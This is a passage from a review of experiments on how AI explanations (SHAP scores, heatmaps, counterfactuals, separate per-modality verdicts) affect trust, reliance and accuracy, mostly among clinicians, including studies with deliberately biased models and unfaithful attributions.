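Feature attribution had an effect of 0.11 over prediction alone, compared with 0.07 for similar examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals, which show how the input would have to change to reverse the prediction. These differences were not statistically significant. Haag could not test whether more valid explanations help more, because most studies didn't report the necessary measures. Faithful attributions may therefore help more than the small average effect, or faithfulness may make little difference to operators.

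### Pooled results on trust

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, pooled 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.2 between explainability and trust. Their table gives 0.196 (95% interval 0.174 to 0.218), but their text also gives 0.194 (0.174 to 0.210). They call the association both "moderate" and "weak". Weak is the better description, since a correlation of 0.196 accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust. The association also differed considerably between studies (I² = 78%).

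A correlation also doesn't show that adding explanations raises trust. For instance, people who already trust a system may find it easier to understand. Atf and Lewis did not separate experiments that added explanations from surveys of people's impressions, and 60 of their 90 studies measured trust with questionnaires.

The two meta-analyses are compatible, because they measure different outcomes. Explanations could make people somewhat more trusting and leave their decisions almost unchanged.

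### Clinicians given SHAP scores

*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) reports a trial with 63 surgeons and physicians. Each clinician received advice in three forms: the result alone, the result with SHAP scores, and the result with SHAP scores and a clinical explanation. The order varied between clinicians. The main outcome was the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (model's answer − first answer)

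A weight of 0 means that the clinician ignored the advice, and 1 means that the clinician adopted it completely.

| Clinicians | Result alone | With SHAP | With SHAP and clinical explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Fellows | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Faculty | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.73 |

Senior doctors gave the least weight to results without explanations and showed the largest increase when they received explanations. The increase among fellows was not statistically significant. Ratings of trust, satisfaction and usability also rose, and they correlated with acceptance of the advice.

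However, a clear rise in trust did not always come with a clear change in behaviour. Among clinicians in surgical departments, the average trust score on a questionnaire rose clearly, from 25.1 with the result alone to 30.9 with both explanations. Their weight of advice rose from 0.48 to 0.58, which could be due to chance, although the group may have been too small to reveal a real change.

The weight of advice rises when a clinician moves towards the advice, whether the advice is right or wrong, so it measures reliance but not whether that reliance is appropriate. The trial's result on this measure therefore shows that a clinical explanation makes advice more persuasive, but doesn't establish that the explanation improves decisions.

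The advantage of the clinical explanation could also come from its wording rather than from any extra information about the model. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) compared SHAP with a form of occlusion, which removes inputs to measure their effect, among medical students and members of the public. Participants reported more trust in the occlusion explanations and found them easier to understand. When the researchers accounted for format, only text-based occlusion beat chart-based SHAP, so the preference seemed to be mainly for text. If so, an unfaithful attribution in clear prose could win more trust than a faithful one in a chart.

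### Clinicians' stated trust in other experiments

Adding an explanation doesn't always raise trust. *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* (2023) compared clinicians' responses to a model's score with and without an explanation. The explanation did not significantly change their trust, satisfaction or understanding of how the model had produced its recommendation. Between 57% and 74% of clinicians responded positively to the score alone, which those with less expertise tended to find more helpful.

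In 2024, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* reported the opposite result for images of skin lesions. Clinicians' trust in the AI's decisions was 17.5% higher with explanations than with the AI's diagnosis alone. But clinicians saw the explanations in a later phase of the study, so growing familiarity with the system may account for some of the increase.

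Clinicians' trust depended more on whether they agreed with the AI's diagnosis than on the explanation. The average trust score was 7.55 when they agreed and 4.8 when they did not. The AI's confidence made no difference, with average scores of 6.95 for high-confidence predictions and 6.96 for low-confidence ones. Trust based on agreement does little to protect against mistakes that the clinician and the model share.

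Other studies measure only opinions. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, 12 cardiologists read reports that a language model had written from SHAP scores for normal and abnormal heartbeats. Eleven agreed that the reports increased trust in the model's prediction. They did not rate the predictions without the reports, and the survey did not measure how well they diagnosed patients with them.

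*Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (Abbaspour Onari, Magister and colleagues, 2025) reports a much less favourable response. Its model recognises distal myopathy, a group of genetic muscle diseases, on MRI scans with an accuracy of about 95%. "Multimodal" refers to the model's combination of two image networks, and it uses no text or tables. Seven radiologists with one to nine years of experience examined five saliency maps, which the researchers chose to include both better and worse examples. Five radiologists said they distrusted the model, and the other two tended to distrust it. None agreed that the maps avoided irrelevant areas.

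The radiologists had good reason to doubt the maps. On average, blurring the regions the maps ranked highest changed the model's output hardly more than blurring the lowest-ranked regions. But an unfaithful map is not evidence that the diagnosis is wrong, and rejecting a model that is right 95% of the time could be underreliance. The study can't show whether radiologists would underrely on the model, because it didn't measure decisions made with the model's help. It also had no group that saw the predictions without the maps, so it can't show that the maps lowered trust.

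*A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2025) reports that studies with clinicians typically have fewer than 25 participants. Stated attitudes are still worth measuring, because the 2026 review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found that they consistently predicted whether clinicians accepted AI recommendations. It also found that clinicians often could not reliably tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones.

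### SHAP scores for loan applications

Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, asked 288 members of the public to accept or reject loan applications described by 11 features. One group had no AI help. A second saw a random forest's prediction, its confidence and its overall accuracy of 83%. The other four groups saw the same information plus one type of explanation each: SHAP scores, similar applicants, an if-then rule or counterfactuals. After eight practice cases with feedback, each person decided eight more without feedback and earned a small bonus for each correct decision.

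SHAP scores did not significantly improve accuracy. The estimated odds of a correct decision were about 40% higher with SHAP scores, but the p-value was 0.035, and Cau and Spano had set a threshold of 0.01 because they were testing several hypotheses. The result is compatible with a modest benefit or none. In written comments, eight people found the scores helpful, and ten wanted to know more about where the weights came from.

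The AI's stated confidence had a much clearer effect. The odds that people agreed with the AI were more than three times as high when its confidence was high. But confidence was a poor guide in these cases. The researchers had deliberately included many errors, so the AI was right on only two of the four high-confidence cases and three of the four low-confidence ones. Its overall accuracy, five out of eight, was well below the stated 83%. People received no feedback during the main session that would have revealed this.

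Counterfactuals may have helped people resist wrong advice from the AI. If Cau and Spano's follow-up analysis used the AI's errors as its reference case, counterfactuals more than doubled the odds of a correct decision when the AI was wrong and made almost no difference when it was right. Cau and Spano instead conclude that counterfactuals improved decisions overall but sometimes confused people when the AI was right. The first interpretation is simpler and would mean that people relied on the AI more appropriately, but the analysis was exploratory and the AI was wrong in only three of the eight cases.

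### Separate verdicts from photographs and a table

The closest experiment to one with tables and text used tables and photographs. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people with experience of buying or evaluating used cars to judge whether asking prices were reasonable. Each participant judged 16 listings, which contained photographs and a table of specifications such as mileage and registration year. GPT-5.1 gave an overall verdict on each listing and was right for 75% of the listings.

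Some participants saw only the overall verdict. Others also saw one verdict based on the photographs and another based on the table. Half of each group also received a written explanation for each verdict they saw.

| What participants saw | Right advice followed | Wrong advice rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 68% | 44% | 62% |
| Overall and separate verdicts | 72% | 36% | 63% |
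| Overall verdict with explanation | 72% | 40% | 64% |
| All verdicts with explanations | 77% | 35% | 67% |

Accuracy rose from the first row to the last because participants followed the AI's advice more often. They got no better at recognising errors. The AI was right more often than they were, so following it more often helped them overall, although anyone who had always followed it would have scored 75%.

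Appropriate reliance increased as Mishra and colleagues measure it, which is by the percentage of correct decisions. There is no evidence that it increased under the definition Raees and Papangelis adopt, which requires telling right advice from wrong.

Across all cases, explanations raised accuracy by about three percentage points, which was statistically significant in the researchers' planned one-sided test. The separate verdicts raised accuracy by about two points, which was not significant, but they significantly reduced how often people rejected wrong advice.

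This reduction came from cases where the photographs and the table led to the same verdict. In these cases, showing people the separate verdicts made them follow more of the right advice (80%, up from 71%) but reject less of the wrong advice (25%, down from 37.5%). When the two verdicts conflicted, showing them changed almost nothing. Participants therefore trusted the advice more when they saw the verdicts agree, but did not become more cautious when they saw them conflict.

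The researchers chose the listings so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether the verdicts agreed or conflicted. Agreement therefore did not make the AI more likely to be right. In real use, agreement might be informative, and people who received feedback might learn when to rely on it. The experiment shows only that people took agreement as reassurance without evidence that it was reliable.

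The separate verdicts came from independent requests to GPT-5.1, one with only the photographs and one with only the table. They were also not attributions, because they show what the model concluded from each modality alone rather than how much each contributed when the model received both. The overall verdict could have depended almost entirely on the table even when the photographs alone led to the same answer.

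### Attributions over a table and a text together

None of these experiments gave operators a single set of attribution scores covering both table columns and words. Mishra and colleagues wrote that researchers could compute outputs for each modality but had not tested them with people deciding whether to follow a combined prediction. The evidence on operators therefore comes almost entirely from explanations of a single modality and may not apply to records that combine tables and text.

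A record that combines a table and text can state the same fact twice. If an explanation highlights both a raised lactate in the table and the sentence in the note that reports it, a clinician could take them as two independent signs of danger, although both come from one blood test. The reaction to agreement in the car experiment makes this risk plausible, but participants in that experiment did not see highlighted words or duplicated measurements.

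Attributions might also help more with a note than with a short table. In the loan experiment, participants could read all 11 features themselves, so the SHAP scores didn't direct them to anything they couldn't easily find. A hospital note can run to hundreds of words, and a highlighted phrase might lead a hurried doctor to a fact they would otherwise have missed. The doctor could then check that fact against the patient, which would give evidence about both the case and the model. Small average effects in single-modality experiments don't rule out this benefit.

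To measure how attributions affect clinicians' decisions, researchers could show clinicians the same records and predictions with no attributions, with separate scores for the table and the note, or with one ranking that covers both. They would need to record how often clinicians followed correct predictions and how often they followed incorrect ones. Some records should repeat a laboratory result from the table in the note, to test whether clinicians count it twice.

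## What operators do when the model or the explanation is wrong

An explanation could be most useful when the prediction is wrong, if it lets the operator see the mistake. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration calls for a model's logic to be as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review its reasoning. In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and other researchers at the university published a test of this idea in the medical journal JAMA.

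### Biased models of respiratory failure

The experiment included 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They reviewed cases of acute respiratory failure, including each patient's symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause. Each clinician assessed two patients without AI, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. About half of the clinicians (226), chosen at random, also saw heatmaps of the X-ray areas that the model had used. According to The Hospitalist, accuracy was the number of correct diagnoses divided by the number of assessments.

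Researchers trained one biased model to predict age and presented its output as a prediction of pneumonia, so it gave a high probability of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023) reports that another biased model tended to predict heart failure in overweight people. Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%.

| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | 95% interval |
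|---|---|---|
| Standard prediction | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard prediction with heatmap | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased prediction | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased prediction with heatmap | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

When the model was biased, clinicians with heatmaps were 2.3 points more accurate than those without, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2. The heatmaps may therefore have made no difference, but they could also have undone more than half of the loss in accuracy caused by the biased model.

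In the published examples, the heatmaps showed the fault. For the pneumonia model, they marked bones outside the lungs, where low density is a sign of age, and for the heart-failure model, they marked body fat. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it. A reader can therefore miss a model's fault even when the explanation correctly shows the evidence the model used.

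Attributions for words and columns might work better or worse than these heatmaps. A heatmap marks a place on the image without naming what the model found there, so a clinician has to work out that a highlighted collarbone means "this patient is old". A table attribution would give age a high score. But older people do get pneumonia more often, so a clinician might accept age as a good reason and overlook that the model was using nothing else. The experiment did not test word or column attributions, so its estimate for heatmaps may not apply to them. The harm from the biased predictions is more likely to carry over, since it occurred even when no explanation was shown.

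### Correct judgements given up for wrong advice

*Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations of tabular data. 200 members of the public judged whether each of 12 used cars was worth more or less than $15,000, then saw a random forest's answer and could change their minds. Of these participants, 102 also saw SHAP scores for a few features. The random forest was 98% accurate, but the researchers altered some of its inputs so that its advice was right only half the time.

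On average, each participant abandoned a correct judgement for wrong advice about once across the 12 cars, and corrected a wrong judgement 0.6 times. The advice therefore led to about 0.4 fewer correct decisions per participant.

Matschak and colleagues conclude that explanations can increase the number of correct judgements people abandon. Their survey asked how transparent and competent the AI seemed and how far it was responsible for the outcome. A statistical model then divided the association between perceived transparency and abandoned correct judgements into three paths:

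| Path | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Direct | −0.255 |
| Through trust in the AI's competence | 0.796 × 0.265 = 0.211 |
| Through giving the AI responsibility | 0.664 × 0.327 = 0.217 |
| Total | 0.173 |

People who found the AI more transparent tended to trust its competence more and give it more responsibility, and both were associated with following wrong advice. After accounting for trust and responsibility, however, finding the AI more transparent was associated with following wrong advice less, which would fit the hope that understanding the advice helps people reject it when it is wrong.

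The evidence that SHAP scores caused this is weak. Only the scores were randomly assigned, and their correlation with abandoned correct judgements was 0.105, which is not statistically significant with 200 people. In the statistical model, showing the scores raised perceived transparency by 0.192. Multiplying this by the total of 0.173 gives an effect of about 0.03. The survey also came after the 12 judgements, so people who had followed the AI's advice may have justified doing so by rating it as competent.

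The harm was also less one-sided than it appears from the three paths, because perceived transparency had almost the same total association with correcting wrong judgements (0.174) as with abandoning correct ones. This matches the experiment by Mishra and colleagues, where people given more information about the AI's reasoning followed more of its advice but got no better at recognising errors.

### Right advice with a false explanation

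A false explanation can do harm even when the advice is right. In *Don't Be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2025), 160 people worked with an AI that sometimes gave correct advice with an incorrect explanation. The participants picked up the flawed reasoning, and the effect lasted after the AI was gone. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes that study's task as classifying architectural styles and notes that wrong explanations made people less accurate both with the AI and later on their own.

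Cabitza and Natali (2024) paired accurate advice with misleading explanations in logic puzzles and found that the explanations influenced participants' decisions. They call this effect of explainable AI (XAI) the "XAI halo effect". *Imperfections of XAI* (2025) also found, in a study of 136 participants, that flawed explanations affected participants' reliance on the AI and their accuracy when using it.

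For hospitals, the lasting effect may matter most. If a junior doctor repeatedly sees correct predictions credited to irrelevant words, decisions made with the model could look fine while the doctor learns the wrong signs of a disease. However, these experiments used explanations that were wrong about the case, which is different from being unfaithful to the model. A doctor can learn the same wrong signs from a faithful attribution if the model relies on a shortcut.

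*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a test on clinical data that comes closer to simulating unfaithful attributions. The researchers created false explanations by shuffling the scores among the features. Clinicians chose a dose alone, then with the AI's suggested dose, and finally with both the suggested dose and a false explanation, without being told that the explanation was false. The test covered only 10 cases, and experts made sure that none of the shuffled explanations matched a plausible clinical scenario. This should make the false explanations easier to recognise than an unfaithful attribution that looks sensible.

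### Whether people notice an unfaithful attribution

Baer and colleagues varied faithfulness in smaller steps. They created curves of 200 points, each containing a peak or a valley 30 points long, hidden among random bumps of similar size. A simulated AI labelled each curve A or B depending on whether it contained a peak or a valley. A heatmap was supposed to mark the part that determined the label, but for some participants the researchers shifted it sideways so it covered only 85%, 70% or 55% of that part.

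Each of the 200 participants saw heatmaps of only one quality level. They practised on 20 curves, learning the AI's answer after each, and then predicted its answers for 20 more without feedback. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| Overlap with the true region | AI's answer predicted correctly | Participants who named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
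| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Accuracy was significantly lower at 70% and 55% overlap than at 100%. The difference between 85% and 100% was inconclusive, so the experiment doesn't show whether users would benefit from a slightly more faithful attribution method. With perfect heatmaps (100% overlap), 23 of the 51 participants predicted at least 80% of the answers correctly, while many others scored close to chance. With 70% or 55% overlap, nobody got more than 75% right.

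Many participants did not notice that their heatmaps were poor. The share who agreed that they understood how the AI worked was 59% at full overlap, 40% at 70% overlap and 37% at 55% overlap. Participants' ratings of the explanations correlated with their ability to predict the AI only when the heatmaps were perfect, and then only modestly (0.28 to 0.43). Hospital staff surveyed about an attribution method could therefore rate it favourably even if it is unfaithful.

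This evidence is indirect because nobody had to choose between a faithful heatmap and an unfaithful one. The curves were also deliberately meaningless so that people couldn't use prior knowledge. Clinicians, by contrast, know what a lactate result means, which could help them spot a strange attribution. It could also lead them to reject a faithful attribution for a model that works in a strange way, or to accept an unfaithful one that agrees with medical textbooks.

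### How an explanation can hide a mistake

One possible mechanism is that people take the existence of an explanation as a sign of competence. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) notes that providing explanations can increase trust in an AI's recommendations, in some cases regardless of their quality. Mishra and colleagues cite an experiment in which explanations with no useful content had this effect. The associations with trust in Matschak and colleagues' survey are consistent with this mechanism but can't establish it.

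Checking an explanation also takes effort, while accepting the advice takes a second. To check a list of ten highlighted words and measurements, a clinician has to find each one in the record, read the surrounding text and decide whether it supports the prediction. Matschak and colleagues did not measure effort directly, but they suggest that people who make many similar decisions save effort by looking for signs that the system is reliable, and check less if they feel the AI shares responsibility for the result.

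An operator who is shown an explanation and still follows wrong advice may have misread the explanation or never looked at it. Mishra and colleagues can't distinguish the two because they did not record whether participants looked at the separate verdicts. Eye tracking could distinguish them, and *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* describes a suitable setting, in which intensive-care physicians examined simulated sepsis patients and prescribed fluids and blood-pressure drugs after receiving safe or unsafe AI recommendations.

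Plausible features can also hide a bad model. An explanation for a pneumonia prediction that highlights "cough", "fever" and a raised white cell count will probably convince a clinician, even if the model gave these features far too much weight or missed a sentence giving another obvious cause for the symptoms. An attribution shows the evidence the model used, so readers have to notice for themselves what it left out. Mishra and colleagues also cite research in which showing people how a model reached its answer made them less likely to notice large errors, perhaps because they studied the model's reasoning and paid less attention to the case.

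Operators may continue to rely too much on an AI for some time after seeing it make mistakes. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) reviews six studies and reports that people's stated trust can fall more than their reliance does after an AI makes mistakes. However, only one of the six studies deliberately introduced errors, so this finding needs more support.

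### Withholding doubtful predictions

If clinicians can't recognise a wrong prediction from its explanation, the software could hide predictions that are likely to be wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 259 clinicians from nine US states, again using patients with acute respiratory failure. Clinicians treated three patients without AI and six with it. For a random half of the clinicians, the software replaced doubtful predictions with the message "the model defers to you" but still showed the predictions for the patient's other possible conditions.

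The results below cover only the predictions the software marked as doubtful. A missed treatment means the patient had the condition and the clinician did not treat it.

| What clinicians saw | Correct treatment decisions | Missed treatments | Unnecessary treatments |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Doubtful prediction shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Doubtful prediction withheld | 55% | 42% | 41% |

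Withholding the predictions brought unnecessary treatments back to about the level without AI, but missed treatments stayed as high as when clinicians saw the wrong predictions. This is a poor result for these patients, because failing to treat respiratory failure may do more harm than giving unnecessary treatment. The five-point gain in accuracy is also uncertain, because the main analysis compared each group with unaided decisions rather than with the other group.

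Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have read the message as a sign that the condition was absent. The researchers had tried to prevent this by making participants confirm that the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition". The share of treatments missed was 2 percentage points higher with AI than without it among clinicians who had used decision-support software before, and 13 points higher among the rest. But the experienced users were also older and more likely to be physicians, so experience may not explain the difference.

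Simulations can miss this problem. In 2023, *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* combined existing readings of chest X-rays from physicians and a model. Letting the model read each X-ray first and pass uncertain ones to a physician was more accurate than using either alone. The simulation assumes that physicians judge an X-ray the same way when they know the model has passed it on, but the clinicians in the later experiment did not quite do so.

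Even that experiment favored the method, because the software used the patients' true diagnoses to identify doubtful predictions. It therefore withheld every wrong prediction, and only about 11% of the predictions it withheld were correct. A real system would have to estimate which of its predictions were wrong and would miss some.

### Deciding first, showing uncertainty and training

Another remedy is to make people commit to a judgement before they see the advice. Mishra and colleagues cite research in which forcing people to think before accepting advice reduced overreliance but required more effort. Matschak and colleagues also recommend recording a first judgement, but their own participants had already made one and still gave up a correct judgement about once in 12 cars. The step may have helped, but there was no group without it for comparison. Their study did not test their other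 proposals, such as warning users that an explanation may be imprecise or reminding them that the final decision is theirs.

Showing the model's uncertainty can help only if the model is less accurate when it is less certain. In the chest X-ray simulation, the model was often right when physicians were unsure, and physicians did better when the model was unsure, so they could have used its confidence to decide when to rely on it. In the loan experiment described earlier, the model's confidence was a poor guide, yet it still swayed people. Developers would therefore need to check the model's confidence at the hospital where clinicians will use it.

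When a model combines a table and a text, disagreement between the two could serve as a warning. Mishra and colleagues propose showing the separate predictions from each only when they conflict, which would avoid the false reassurance people took from agreement. They haven't tested this, and relying on it would require evidence that conflicts predict errors in the model concerned.

A second opinion carries a different risk. Mishra and colleagues report that in *Does More Advice Help?* (2024), a second opinion that disagreed with the AI made people rely on the AI less, whether or not the AI was right. General scepticism is harmful when the AI is usually right. In the used-car experiment, participants rejected correct advice in 20.8% of all judgements and wrong advice in 9.7%. If a warning led to more rejections in the same ratio, it would cause about two errors for each one it prevented.

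How well training works may depend on whether the explanations are faithful. In Baer and colleagues' experiment, every group practised predicting the AI with the same amount of feedback, but only the group with perfect heatmaps clearly did better than guessing during practice, from about the seventh curve. This suggests that a hospital should test its attribution method before it trains staff to use it, although participants practised on only 20 curves, far fewer than the cases a clinician would see in a year.

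### Explanations that can be checked against the record

*In Search of Verifiability* argues that explanations rarely help a person working with an AI outperform both the person alone and the AI alone, and that they are useful to the extent that they let the person verify the AI's recommendation. By this standard, a highlighted phrase has an advantage over a heatmap on an image of a bone, because a clinician can read the sentence around the phrase.

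Existing results don't show whether words or columns are easier to check. *Does More Advice Help?* cites one study in which feature-based explanations did not help people detect toxic comments, and another in which they improved predictions of whether defendants would reoffend. The first task used text and the second used a table, but the tasks also differed in difficulty and in what participants already knew, so the type of data may have little to do with the difference in results.

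Clinicians can catch some errors quickly by checking the record. If an attribution highlights "melena" and the note reads "no melena", the model may have missed the negation. If it highlights a height of 170 cm that nobody measured, the number came from the software. Linking each highlighted item to its place in the record would make these checks faster, and linking a laboratory result to the sentence that repeats it would stop a clinician from counting one blood test twice.

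But a clinician who checks the record can confirm only that a fact is there, not that the model relied on it or gave it a sensible weight. To find that out, the clinician would need to change the input and see the new prediction. If the pneumonia model had taken age from a table, entering 60 for an 84-year-old would have exposed the shortcut in seconds. The loan experiment gave only tentative evidence that counterfactuals like this help people resist wrong advice. A direct test would give clinicians a biased model that uses tables and notes, let half of them edit the record and rerun the model, and count how many wrong predictions each group rejected.
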